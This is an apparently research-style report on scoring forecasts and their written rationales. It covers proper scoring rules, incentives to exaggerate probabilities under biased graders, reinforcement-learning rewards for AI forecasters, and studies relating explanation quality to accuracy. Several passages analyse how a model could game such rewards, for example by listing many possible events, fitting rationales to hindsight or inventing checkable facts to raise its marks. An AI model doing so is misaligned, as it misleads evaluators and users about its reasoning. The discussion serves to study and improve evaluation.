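The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster can't change it by changing her report. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for reporting a probability p that differs from her belief q. It is zero when p = q, which is why the Brier score is proper.

Now suppose the platform ranks forecasters by their text grade minus their Brier loss. If the grade doesn't depend on p, the best report is still p = q. But suppose the grade rises steadily with p, by b in total as p goes from 0 to 1. The part of her expected result that depends on p is then:

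bp − (p − q)²

The slope of this expression is b − 2(p − q), which is zero at p = q + b/2. The best report is therefore q + b/2, capped at 1. With q = 0.60 and b = 0.20, it is 0.70. Exaggerating from 0.60 to 0.70 raises her expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.25 but raises her text grade by 0.02, for a net gain of 0.01.

Graders who like boldness cause a related problem. Suppose the grade rises by 0.20 for each unit of distance between p and 50%. To maximise her total, a forecaster who believes 60% should then report 70%, and one who believes 40% should report 30%. Someone who believes exactly 50% does best by reporting 40% or 60%, so no one would report a number between those two, even though many questions are that uncertain. The forecasts would look decisive, but events given 70% would happen only 60% of the time.

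The effect also depends on how heavily the text is weighted. If the text counts three times as much as the Brier score, a slope of b = 0.20 has the same effect as b = 0.60 under equal weights, and a forecaster who believes 60% should report 90%. A platform could correct for this if it knew b, but b may differ from grader to grader. The platform can estimate the average b by giving some graders a rationale with 60% attached and others the same rationale with 80%. If the second group's marks are 0.04 higher on average, b is about 0.20.

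Hiding the number from graders keeps it from directly influencing how they mark the explanation, but they may still give confident prose higher marks than cautious prose. A forecaster who writes "a cut is almost certain" to please the graders then has to raise her number to match, or lose marks for coherence.

Coherence marks depend on the reported probability, p, by design. Suppose a forecaster believes 60%, her text implies 80%, and her coherence penalty is the squared distance between 80% and her report. If accuracy and coherence are weighted equally, her best report is 70%. She can also rewrite the text to imply 60%, which is what the platform wants. A bot that generates its text and number in separate steps may be able to change only the number.

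### Scoring the text against later events

Graders aren't the only way to assess a text, because parts of it may come true or fail. One method is to turn its dated claims into forecasts with their own probabilities. The Norland forecaster could write:

> I give an 85% chance that April inflation is below 3%. I put the chance of a cut by 30 June at 75% if it is and 40% if it isn't.

The three numbers imply 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.40, or about 70%, so a reader can check their coherence with arithmetic. If April inflation turns out to be 2.6%, the first claim can be scored weeks before the deadline, with a Brier score of (0.85 − 1)² ≈ 0.02. The 75% can be scored when the main question resolves, but the 40% can't be scored because its condition didn't occur.

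Forecasters could abuse this method by adding easy claims. A forecaster who gives 99% to "The committee will meet on 12 May" will almost certainly earn a near-perfect score, but that score reveals nothing about the argument. It would be safer for someone else to choose claims that the conclusion depends on, before anyone knows how they turned out. Each score should also be compared with other forecasters' scores on the same claim. Even then, events can't settle every part of an argument. For example, inflation may fall and the bank may cut rates, but for a different reason.

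*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) checks dated events in an AI's reasoning against what later happened, though the events don't have individual probabilities. AI agents forecast past events using only articles from before a simulated date. They submit a probability, their sources and, in some versions, a diagram of the events they expect to lead to the outcome. After resolution, another AI system builds a diagram of the events that mattered. A program then counts how many of the five most important events the forecaster included and dated to within seven days.

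Chi and colleagues report accuracy, sources and reasoning separately, and a combined score would have hidden their main finding. On average, agents with search answered 68.8% of questions correctly, compared with 58.7% for models without it. Agents that searched and also drew a diagram answered 64.4% correctly, although they found 9.8% of the key events, twice as many as agents that drew diagrams without searching.

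This reasoning score has two weaknesses. It measures only how many key events the forecaster found and doesn't penalize listing events that never happen, so a forecaster can raise it by listing many possible events. The list of key events also depends on hindsight. If a bank collapse leads to a rate cut, a forecaster who gave the collapse a 2% chance and left it out loses marks, even if 2% was reasonable.

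A different method turns the whole text into a number and scores that. Clements and Reade (2020), in *Forecasting and forecast narratives*, did this with the Bank of England's quarterly Inflation Reports from 1997 to 2018. They classified 3,000 common words as positive (scored 1), negative (scored −1) or neutral. Words such as "really" double the score of the next word, ones like "slightly" halve it, and "not" reverses it. A program adds up the scores in a report and divides by the number of sentences.

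The program makes obvious mistakes. It gives the sentence "Employment has recovered somewhat but unemployment remains elevated" a score of 1.5, partly because it counts "elevated" as good news. The scores also measure mood rather than growth or inflation. To convert the latest score into a growth rate, Clements and Reade fitted a straight line to the mood scores and actual growth of the previous ten quarters. They did the same for inflation.

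The Bank's own forecasts were more accurate than those derived from the text, though the difference was statistically significant only for the nearer quarters. The text did contain some extra information, which helped to predict the errors in the Bank's growth forecasts for the current quarter and the next one, but not in its inflation forecasts. Clements and Reade warn that testing eight horizons makes a false positive more likely, and that they tested the relationship on the same data they used to estimate it. An earlier version of *Forecasting and Forecast Narratives* reported that changes in tone could predict later changes in the Bank's forecasts, but the published version found no evidence of this.

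A simpler way to get a number from an AI rationale is to use the graders' estimates of what it implies. If they think the Norland text implies 55% and the bank cuts, the text scores 0.20 and the stated 70% scores 0.09. Over many questions, a developer could see whether the text or the number was the better forecast. But this doesn't measure whether the text was sound. An invented claim that most of the committee favored a cut would raise the graders' estimates and improve the text's score whenever the bank cut.

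### Scoring the text by what its readers learn

A text can also be scored by the forecasts readers make from it. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a way to train models by applying a proper scoring rule to these forecasts. The expected score is highest when the forecasts match the true probabilities.

A reader may have known most of it already, so a usefulness score compares her forecasts before and after reading:

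usefulness = (forecast before − outcome)² − (forecast after − outcome)²

If the reader moves from 50% to 65% and the bank cuts rates, the explanation scores 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13. If the bank doesn't cut, it scores 0.25 − 0.42 = −0.17. This score is as noisy as any other outcome-based score, so measuring it reliably takes many questions and readers. It also depends on the reader, since a badly informed one has more to learn.

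Readers may respond to the number and ignore the explanation. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), AI models improved their forecasts after seeing only the median forecast of a human crowd. An experimenter should therefore show some readers the probability alone and others the probability with the explanation. The difference in accuracy between the two groups measures what the explanation adds.

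*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly defines the value of an explanation as how much it is expected to improve the decisions of someone who already has the data and the prediction. It proves that an ideally rational reader would gain nothing, because the explanation comes entirely from data she already has. Real readers can still benefit, because they overlook things and because a forecast rationale may cite sources they have never seen.

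Experiments with AI rationales have found small or uncertain benefits. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, read the whole group's forecasts and reasoning, and then made another forecast. The researchers measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 worked together with the same information, the log loss of their median forecast fell from 0.501 to 0.481 (p = 0.017). Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

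That is weak evidence for the value of the text. The researchers ran four such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and multiplying the p-value by four, a standard correction, gives 0.068. The models also received each other's probabilities, so the improvement may have come from those alone.

AI help can improve people's forecasts even when the quality of its advice seems to matter little. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) found that people with either of two AI assistants forecast more accurately than a control group. One assistant was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and the other was a "noisy" version. The study didn't detect a significant difference between them, though it used only six questions.

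An explanation can also persuade readers without informing them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that, on everyday multiple-choice questions, AI arguments for an answer made people rate implausible answers as more plausible and very plausible answers as less so. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people moved towards an AI's answer, and that showing them arguments for both possible answers did not make them more accurate overall. An exploratory analysis suggested that the arguments helped when the AI's answer was wrong.

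AI readers would make usefulness easier to measure, because an experimenter can give the same model a question with and without the rationale as often as she likes. UChicago News' *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves* describes notes that would suit such a test. The economists Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy had AI models learn to predict how share prices react to company earnings and record what they learned in readable notes. The best models explained about 17% of same-day price moves, compared with about 5% for the standard measure. If the notes also helped smaller, cheaper models, the size of the improvement would measure the notes' usefulness.

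### Holding people accountable for reasoning or results

Organisations have to decide what to reward as well as what to measure. Chang and colleagues studied this choice in a ten-month tournament that offered 1,850 forecasters up to 137 questions on world events. All forecasters in the main experiment received the same training, which included looking for base rates and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group was accountable only for accuracy, another only for the quality of its forecasting process, and a hybrid group for both equally.

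Half of the process score came from ratings of the written rationales. The other half came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often and including links. The table gives Brier scores for each group's average forecast on a scale from 0 to 2, which makes them twice as large as they would be on the scale used elsewhere in this report. It also shows how often a rationale led a rater to update her own forecast.

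| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Rationales that led to an update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The group held accountable for accuracy made the best forecasts, and its advantage over the process group grew during the season. The differences between individual forecasters were smaller. Individuals in the accuracy group were slightly more accurate than those in the process group and not detectably different in accuracy from those in the hybrid group.

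Rationales from the process-accountability group persuaded the most raters to update their forecasts. When raters updated, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the improvement was about the same size whichever group the writer belonged to. Some of the improvement may have come from the passage of time, since forecasts tend to get better as a deadline approaches.

Forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate in all three groups, so the results don't show that reasoning is unimportant. People judged only on process had less reason to get the number right, and they could raise half of their score by being more active. A better measure of process might have produced better forecasts.

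The type of task may matter too. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* that process accountability improved judgement in simple tasks but not in more complex ones. Forecasting world events is closer to the complex tasks.

The hybrid group received a combined score, which the derivation above gives reason to avoid. But its raters could not see the probabilities, so a forecaster could not improve her text grade just by reporting a more extreme probability.

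### Training AI forecasters on outcomes, reasoning or both

Developers face the same choice when they train AI forecasters by reinforcement learning, which samples answers from a model, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward serves the role that accountability serves for people, and a model may exploit flaws in the reward more thoroughly than a person would.

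Many developers reward only the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward. When a model gave no readable probability, one version of the reward was −1 and another was −0.25. A forecast of 50% also earns −0.25, so even under the milder rule, a model that reports its true belief should, by its own estimate, score at least as well on average as if it had given no probability.

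Training of this kind can work well. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions generated from news reports and report that it matched much larger commercial models. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on live questions for eight consecutive days. They tested each day's version on the same 500 questions and found that the predictions improved over that period.

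An outcome reward doesn't distinguish a sound argument from a lucky one. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that such a reward could teach a model to write rationales that fit what happened instead of the evidence available beforehand. They don't claim to have observed this.

A proper score can stop rewarding honest probabilities when it is used to train a model. A common training method samples a group of forecasts for the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the subtraction is harmless but the division can change which probability the model learns to report.

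Suppose the true chance of a cut is 60% and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 60%. A small difference between two forecasts changes the Brier score by about 0.8 times that difference if the bank cuts, and 1.2 times if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to the cases where the bank cuts. In the formula from Ye and colleagues, the weights become 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for a cut and 0.4/1.2 = 0.33 for no cut, so training pushes the model towards 0.75/(0.75 + 0.33), or about 69%. This is similar to the example with the biased grader, where a forecast that should be 60% also ends up near 70%.

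Ye and colleagues left out the division. Their method also revisits each question on several dates before it resolves. It improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark, where many questions have several possible answers and scores run higher. Their reward includes small penalties for badly formatted answers and, in one version, for notes that disagree with the forecast. They prove that these penalties leave the best forecast unchanged if a model can forecast as well as possible and still pass every format check.

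Chai and colleagues took the opposite approach and rewarded only the reasoning. Their agent works in stages and ends each one by summarizing its evidence and current probabilities. An AI judge without access to the outcome scores each stage on its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and the accuracy of its summary. Each of these five areas has three criteria, worth up to 2 points each. A stage that earns 23 of the 30 points gets a reward of 0.77, but a stage that contains an invented fact gets −1 regardless of its other scores.

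On 126 Polymarket questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.221. Working in stages improved this to 0.193, training on examples to 0.162, and training on the judge's marks to 0.147 or 0.160, depending on the algorithm. The market price scored 0.134. Training on the judge's marks made a larger difference on 229 ForecastBench questions, improving the score from 0.192 to 0.151 or 0.176.

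These results suggest that a model can become more accurate without using any outcomes during this part of its training. They don't show that training on marks for reasoning works better than training on outcomes, because the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on outcomes. The Polymarket questions also cover less than a week, so some may depend on the same news.

The judge also marks the probability, and the reward contains no Brier score to check that probability against the outcome. A judge that gave higher marks to bold forecasts would train an overconfident model. The better of the two trained models showed no obvious sign of this. It made 26 forecasts with more than 90% confidence and got all of them right.

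Developers can also combine rewards, but how they do so affects whether the model reports its confidence honestly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models on general questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence. Because the point for a correct answer doesn't depend on the stated confidence, the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence. If its answer has probability c of being correct and it reports c, its expected reward is c − c(1 − c) = c², so it also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct.

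*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that replacing the Brier loss with log loss would sometimes make a wrong answer score higher than a plausible one. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would score 0.

*LongTraceRL* (2026) grades question answering on both outcomes and reasoning. The reasoning marks depend on how many relevant names and facts appear in the response. Only correct answers can earn these marks, because otherwise a model could earn them by listing everything it had read. The same rule would suit forecasting poorly. A sound argument for a 60% chance of a cut would earn nothing 40% of the time, so the text grade would again depend partly on luck.

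Brier scores on new questions remain a fair test of a model's forecasts whichever reward developers choose, because the model normally has no influence over what happens. Scores from the judge used in training are no longer a fair test of its explanations, since the model may have learned what that judge scores highly. To find out whether the reasoning has improved, evaluators need a different judge or people who check the claims.

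## Do better explanations go with more accurate forecasts?

Human forecasters who write better explanations tend to be more accurate, but a single explanation is a weak guide to its forecast's accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from tournaments and forecasting sites, where researchers can compare tens of thousands of explanations with what later happened. People wrote all of those explanations, so the findings may not hold for AI systems.

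### What accurate forecasters write

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compares the writing of the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters in a sample of 2,284 from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. It adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty, so forecasters could not reach the top group by picking easy questions.

The accurate forecasters wrote more, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks per rationale, compared with 47 for the inaccurate forecasters. They also quoted outside sources and expressed uncertainty more often, used more numbers and wrote more about the past. The inaccurate forecasters used more emotional language and wrote more about the present and future, with words such as "now", "will" and "soon".

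A program trained on these texts could tell a top forecaster from a bottom one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also work from a forecaster's first rationale alone. Of the 100 people the best version ranked highest, 67 were in the more accurate half. Ranking people by the Brier score of their first forecast put 62 people from that half in the top 100, but that score can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

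These results concern differences between people. Zong and colleagues also tested whether wording distinguishes the same person's good forecasts from her bad ones, using notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted company earnings. An analyst's more accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements, the reverse of the finding across people. One explanation is that skilled forecasters hedge more in general, but each is more often right when she feels sure. The analysts who hedged more had somewhat smaller errors on average, but 19 people are too few to test this explanation. If it is correct, a reviewer who rewards cautious wording might identify better forecasters but favour their worse forecasts.

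Most of this early work counted words without much theory about why they should matter. Psychologists had long argued that people forecast better when they compare a case with similar past cases, so in 2022 Karvetski and colleagues built a classifier to detect such comparisons. According to their later paper, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, such comparisons were among the best predictors of a forecaster's accuracy.

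### Sixty patterns and a single score

The 2026 paper extends the approach to sixty patterns, which it calls Explanation Quality Markers, each with a short definition. For example, "Statistical Reasoning" covers the use of past cases, base rates or a statistical model, and "Simplification Bias" covers reducing a complicated situation to a simple one. The researchers wrote down in advance whether they expected each pattern to go with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither.

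GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then scored every rationale on all sixty patterns. A score of 0 means no sign of the pattern, 1 means partial or mixed evidence, and 2 means clear evidence. The prompt contained the question, its resolution criteria, the date, the forecaster's probability, the rationale and the sixty definitions. In the paper's example, a forecaster put a 2% chance on six-party talks with North Korea resuming before 1 January 2014. He wrote on 20 December that time was running out and that Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. A grader would presumably give this rationale a 2 for "Timing", which covers attention to the time left, and a 0 for "Statistical Reasoning".

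Karvetski and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression, to combine the sixty scores into one. Ordinary regression gives each pattern a weight so that the weighted sum predicts accuracy as well as possible. LASSO adds a penalty for the total size of the weights, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. For single forecasts, 19 patterns kept a nonzero weight. The researchers fitted the weights on about four fifths of the questions and applied them to the rest, then repeated this until every question had been held out once. Each rationale was therefore scored with weights fitted without using the outcome of its own question.

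The data came from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters wrote 424,764 rationales, but many were stock phrases such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appeared more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales, half of which had 35 words or fewer.

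The researchers measured the accuracy of both individual forecasts and forecasters. For each forecast, they subtracted its Brier score from that of the crowd, so a positive result means the forecast beat the crowd. They defined the crowd's forecast as the median of the previous 11 forecasts. For each forecaster with at least ten suitable rationales, they compared her Brier scores with other people's on the same questions and averaged the results over a season.

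For each of the paper's four studies, the table shows how strongly the combined marker score correlated with accuracy, next to the alternative tested. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Alternative to the markers | Single forecasts: markers | Single forecasts: alternative | Forecasters: markers | Forecasters: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older text-analysis methods | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
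| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Human ratings, final tournament season | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Human ratings, 2025 experiment | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The top row covers 122 measures from older methods, including the 2022 classifier and a program that counts words in psychological categories. The researchers registered this comparison in advance and added the other three comparisons later as exploratory work.

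Of the 36 patterns that clearly correlated with a forecaster's accuracy, 34 did so in the direction the researchers had predicted. One exception was "Wallowing in Uncertainty", or complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast. Forecasters who did this were slightly more accurate than others, though the researchers had expected them to be less accurate. This fits the earlier finding that skilled forecasters express more uncertainty.

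The result doesn't depend much on which model scores the rationales. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales, the correlations were 0.15 for single forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters.

### Why the correlations for single forecasts are so low

Even a perfect judge's ratings of explanations would correlate only weakly with the scores of single forecasts, because luck strongly affects each score. Suppose the true chance of a Norland cut and the crowd's forecast are both 60%, half the forecasters say 60%, and the other half say 70%. Suppose also that a judge can tell from the explanations which half each forecaster belongs to.

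Forecasters who say 60% always tie with the crowd. Those who say 70% lose to it by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.098, as in the earlier comparison of these two forecasts. The difference between the two halves adds 0.005² = 0.000025 to the variance of the scores. Luck adds 0.098² = 0.0096 in the 70% half and nothing in the 60% half, or 0.0048 on average. The judge's knowledge therefore accounts for 0.000025 out of 0.004825, or about 0.5% of the variance. The correlation is the square root of that share, about 0.07.

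If each forecaster answers 50 independent questions of this kind and the judge compares their averages, the difference between the halves stays the same, but the variance due to luck falls to 0.0048/50 = 0.000096. The judge's knowledge then accounts for 21% of the variation, and the correlation is 0.45, even though the judge is no better at reading explanations.

Real forecasts differ by more than ten points, so correlations can exceed 0.07. Still, the markers' correlation of 0.19 on single forecasts is better than it looks. But it explains less than 4% of the variation in scores, which is too little to rely on in a particular case.

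Averaging out luck may not explain the whole difference. The forecaster measure uses daily scores over the life of a question, so it rewards people who keep updating, while the measure for single forecasts excludes later updates. Diligent people may both write careful first rationales and update their forecasts more often. Length shows a similar difference. It had almost no correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast, but people who wrote more were somewhat more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.24.

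### Why weak forecasts are easier to find than excellent ones

The markers are mainly useful for spotting poor forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the 55,463 forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score. The lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average, and the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy improved by 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. The pattern for forecasters was similar, though their accuracy rose more noticeably towards the top.

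Part of the reason is that forecasters can lose to a good crowd by much more than they can beat it. If the true probability is q, the crowd says c and a forecaster says f, her expected advantage is (c − q)² − (f − q)². This is at most (c − q)², when f = q. If the true probability is 65% and the crowd says 60%, that maximum is 0.0025. If she says 95%, she can expect to lose to the crowd by 0.0875, which is 35 times as much. An explanation that reveals a bad habit can therefore point to a large loss, while one that shows excellent reasoning can point to only a small gain.

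Readers can also spot some faults in an explanation more easily than they can rule them out. They can see that a forecaster relied on a hunch or ignored every past case, but they can't tell from a careful rationale whether its author overlooked a decisive fact.

An organisation can make only limited use of the scores. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on a question and tried averaging only the best ten or twenty. Choosing people with good past accuracy or high average marker scores improved the results most clearly. Choosing forecasts by the scores of their individual rationales helped little, especially when the researchers used the median, which already limits the influence of outlying forecasts.

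### Past accuracy is still the better guide to a forecaster

When available, a forecaster's track record is a better guide to her accuracy than her prose. Across 990 cases in which a person took part in two successive seasons, accuracy in one season correlated 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the markers. Forecasters who made smaller updates also tended to be more accurate, and average update size did about as well as the markers, at 0.57.

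Some of these correlations may reflect steady participation as well as skill. In this comparison, Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each forecaster's accuracy score by the share of questions they had answered, which pulled occasional forecasters' scores towards zero. Their marker score for forecasters also took account of the number of questions.

The markers are most useful before a track record exists. Scoring a rationale cost less than one cent, and an organisation can do it on the day the forecast arrives. But the 0.55 figure comes from averaging the scores of at least five rationales per person. If a newcomer has written only one rationale, the organisation has only the much weaker signal for single forecasts.

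### What human raters rewarded

In the last tournament season, other forecasters rated selected rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness. They used a checklist from the tournament's training, which covered habits such as looking for comparable cases and considering unlikely events. The raters had already forecast the same questions but could not see the writer's probability. The comparison with the markers uses 5,190 rationales that each had at least three ratings.

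An explanation's average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for the markers. The gap was smaller for forecasters, with correlations of 0.40 for ratings and 0.50 for markers, and with 141 people it could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

Individual raters often disagreed. Their average kappa was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.59 when scoring the patterns, but that was a different task, and deciding whether a rationale mentions a deadline is easier than deciding how useful it is.

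Disagreement between raters is probably not the main reason for the low correlation with accuracy. Each rationale had about 11 ratings, and averaging them cancels out much of the disagreement. Two raters' scores correlated 0.33 on average, so the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 11 ratings a reliability of 11 × 0.33/(1 + 10 × 0.33), or about 0.84. A second panel of 11 similar raters would thus have produced much the same averages, even though these had little to do with accuracy.

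The raters preferred longer rationales. The square root of the word count correlated 0.62 with the average rating and −0.03 with accuracy. (Taking the square root makes ten extra words count for more in a short text than in a long one.) The raters also favoured rationales full of checkable facts. These did tend to accompany more accurate forecasts, but the raters gave the facts more weight than was justified once other patterns were taken into account.

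Raters reasonably tended to mark down hunches, vague generalities and one-sided evidence, all of which were associated with worse forecasts. Their mistake was mostly in how much weight they gave each quality. The estimated weights that best predicted ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with those that best predicted accuracy.

The markers had an advantage over the human ratings because LASSO regression set their weights using 28,542 rationales from the first three seasons and the accuracy of the forecasts. Nobody adjusted the human ratings in this way, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better reader than a person. It would be fairer to ask the model for one overall mark, or to ask people to score separate patterns and then set the weights by regression.

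### A second dataset gives a different result

The 2025 experiment had new forecasters, new questions and a different form of forecast. People estimated quantities by giving their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Karvetski and colleagues used 42,809 of the forecasters' rationales and kept the weights from the old tournament. They changed only five definitions that referred to probabilities.

Here the human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did, with a correlation of 0.19 against 0.16. The difference is small but too large to attribute to chance in a sample of this size. The ratings also distinguished between forecasts across the whole range, while the markers again worked best at the low end. For the 2,221 forecasters with at least ten suitable rationales, the markers had the higher correlation, 0.46 against 0.33.

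This result deserves as much weight as the one from the tournament. It comes from eight times as many rationales, although they cover only 24 questions. Together, the two datasets favour the markers for judging forecasters, but no method is consistently better for judging single forecasts.

Several differences could explain why the raters did better this time. They rated how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecast instead of using the tournament's checklist. The researchers also measured accuracy by ranking forecasts within each question, so a few very bad ones had less influence. The paper does not say whether the raters saw the quantiles along with the text. If they did, they had information that the tournament's raters lacked. They still tended to rate longer rationales higher, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and rating.

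The experiment also helps to rule out hindsight as the reason for the correlations in the tournament data. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so it may have included the outcomes of the 2011 to 2015 questions. This could have lowered the model's scores for explanations of wrong forecasts, much as outcome bias affects human readers. The new questions resolved in summer 2025, so their outcomes could not have affected the scores. The correlations fell only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.16 and from 0.51 to 0.46, so outcomes in the training data probably explain little of the original result.

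### Did the model judge the explanation or the number?

GPT-4o's prompt included the forecaster's probability, which neither the tournament's raters nor the older text-analysis methods had. Some of the markers' lead over both could therefore come from that probability.

The probability alone can indicate a lot about a forecast's accuracy. If the crowd correctly says 60% and a forecaster says 95%, her expected squared error is 0.35², or about 0.12, higher than the crowd's, regardless of what she writes. GPT-4o did not have access to the crowd's forecast, but it could recognize that 95% was extreme.

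This objection applies to the two patterns with the largest weights for single forecasts. The largest positive weight is for "Forecast and Rationale Align", which a grader can't score without the number. The largest negative weight is for "Extreme Confidence". Its definition refers to wording, such as a statement that an event "will" happen, but a model that has just read "99%" may be more likely to find extreme confidence in the text. Karvetski and colleagues note that human raters gave extreme confidence almost no weight, and count this among the raters' errors. But the raters never saw the number, so they couldn't have penalised a forecaster who said 99% but wrote in moderate terms.

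Other research suggests that a forecast's probability is very informative. In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) used 694,442 forecasts from the same tournament to predict whether events would happen. Martin measured success by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. A model that used only a forecast's distance from the crowd scored about 0.6, and adding the forecast's own probability raised this to 0.94. Adding the forecaster's past accuracy and the time left did not improve the score. A weighted average of the crowd's forecasts scored highest, at 0.985.

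Those figures measure how well a model predicts events, not how well it predicts who will beat the crowd. If everyone gives an almost impossible event 2%, the event is easy to predict, but no one beats the crowd. A 2024 study by Shinitzky and colleagues is a closer comparison because it put numbers and text into the same model. According to Martin, the most useful predictors were how extreme a probability was and how far it was from the consensus, followed by the language of the rationale. But that study also predicted events, and it had only 153 participants and 10 questions.

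*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* doesn't report rerunning the markers with the probability hidden. The six prompt variations in its appendices changed the order of the patterns or the format of the answers, but all of them kept the probability. The paper also doesn't compare the markers with a simple score based on the probability alone. Without either test, we can't tell how much of the 0.19 comes from the explanation.

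Another check in the appendices casts doubt on what some markers measure. GPT-4o normally scored all sixty patterns at once, and it rated the text as matching the forecast in nearly every case. When it scored one pattern at a time, it reported clear evidence of a mismatch in 497 of 500 rationales. The researchers suggest that the full list helps the model tell similar patterns apart. Even if it does, a score that changes this much when the other patterns are removed is not a dependable measure of coherence.

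The objection is weaker for comparisons between forecasters. Some of the largest weights in those comparisons were for patterns in the text, including attention to timing, oversimplification and failure to consider past cases. The older methods and the human raters also reached correlations of about 0.4 without seeing any probabilities. People's writing therefore contains information about their skill, even if the markers' extra accuracy comes partly from the numbers.

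### Does teaching the patterns improve forecasts?

A correlation doesn't show that adopting the patterns would improve people's forecasts, since skilled forecasters may write differently anyway. The tournament allows a partial test, because its organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to probability training that covered base rates and common biases.

Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had the training with 199 who did not. The trained group scored higher on five patterns, including "Statistical Reasoning" and "Fact Based", even after an adjustment for their longer rationales. The two groups were almost equally accurate, scoring −0.12 and −0.13 on the scale used for forecasters, where 0 is average.

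The comparison had about 200 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The trained newcomers looked more accurate in one of the three seasons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the result is a reason for caution with AI systems, because their developers can produce any of these patterns by adding a line to the prompt.

### Would the result hold for AI-written rationales?

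*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* weights its markers using only human text, and much of their value comes from detecting careless writing. Weak human rationales are often just a hunch or a bare assertion. Language models rarely write like that, even when their forecasts are poor. If nearly all AI rationales resemble the upper two thirds of the human ones, the markers will do little to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, because accuracy barely changed across that range of human rationales.

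The patterns may also reflect the prompt. Metaculus' prompt asks its bots for the time left and alternative scenarios, so all their rationales should score well on "Timing" and "Scenario Reasoning". If they all do, those scores can't be used to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

A more serious problem is that invented evidence can raise a rationale's score. The "Fact Based" pattern rewards statements with checkable details, but GPT-4o judged only whether the details were there, without looking them up. A Norland rationale with the false claim "five of seven committee members favour a cut" would score better than one with the honest statement "the committee may favour a cut". The pattern closest to a check on evidence, "Source Credibility and Reliability", rewards forecasters who discuss whether a source can be trusted. The researchers dropped it because it appeared in fewer than 1%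 of the human rationales.

Indirect evidence about AI text is mixed. Chai and colleagues trained an agent on marks for its reasoning, and it became more accurate, which suggests that the marks had some connection with accuracy. But the errors they found in other agents' research had no clear connection with wrong predictions.

A direct test would score AI rationales twice, with the probability shown and with it hidden, and compare both results with what the probability alone predicts. It should also fit new weights, since there is no reason to expect weights from human text to suit AI text. Researchers would need about 300 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, or about 3,100 if the correlation for AI text is only 0.05.

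The researchers would also have to separate comparisons between systems from comparisons among one system's forecasts. A more capable model may well write better explanations and make better forecasts, which would produce a high correlation across systems. But someone choosing a system can usually look up its past accuracy. After choosing one, she needs to know which of its forecasts to doubt, and the markers were weakest on single forecasts, even for human forecasters.

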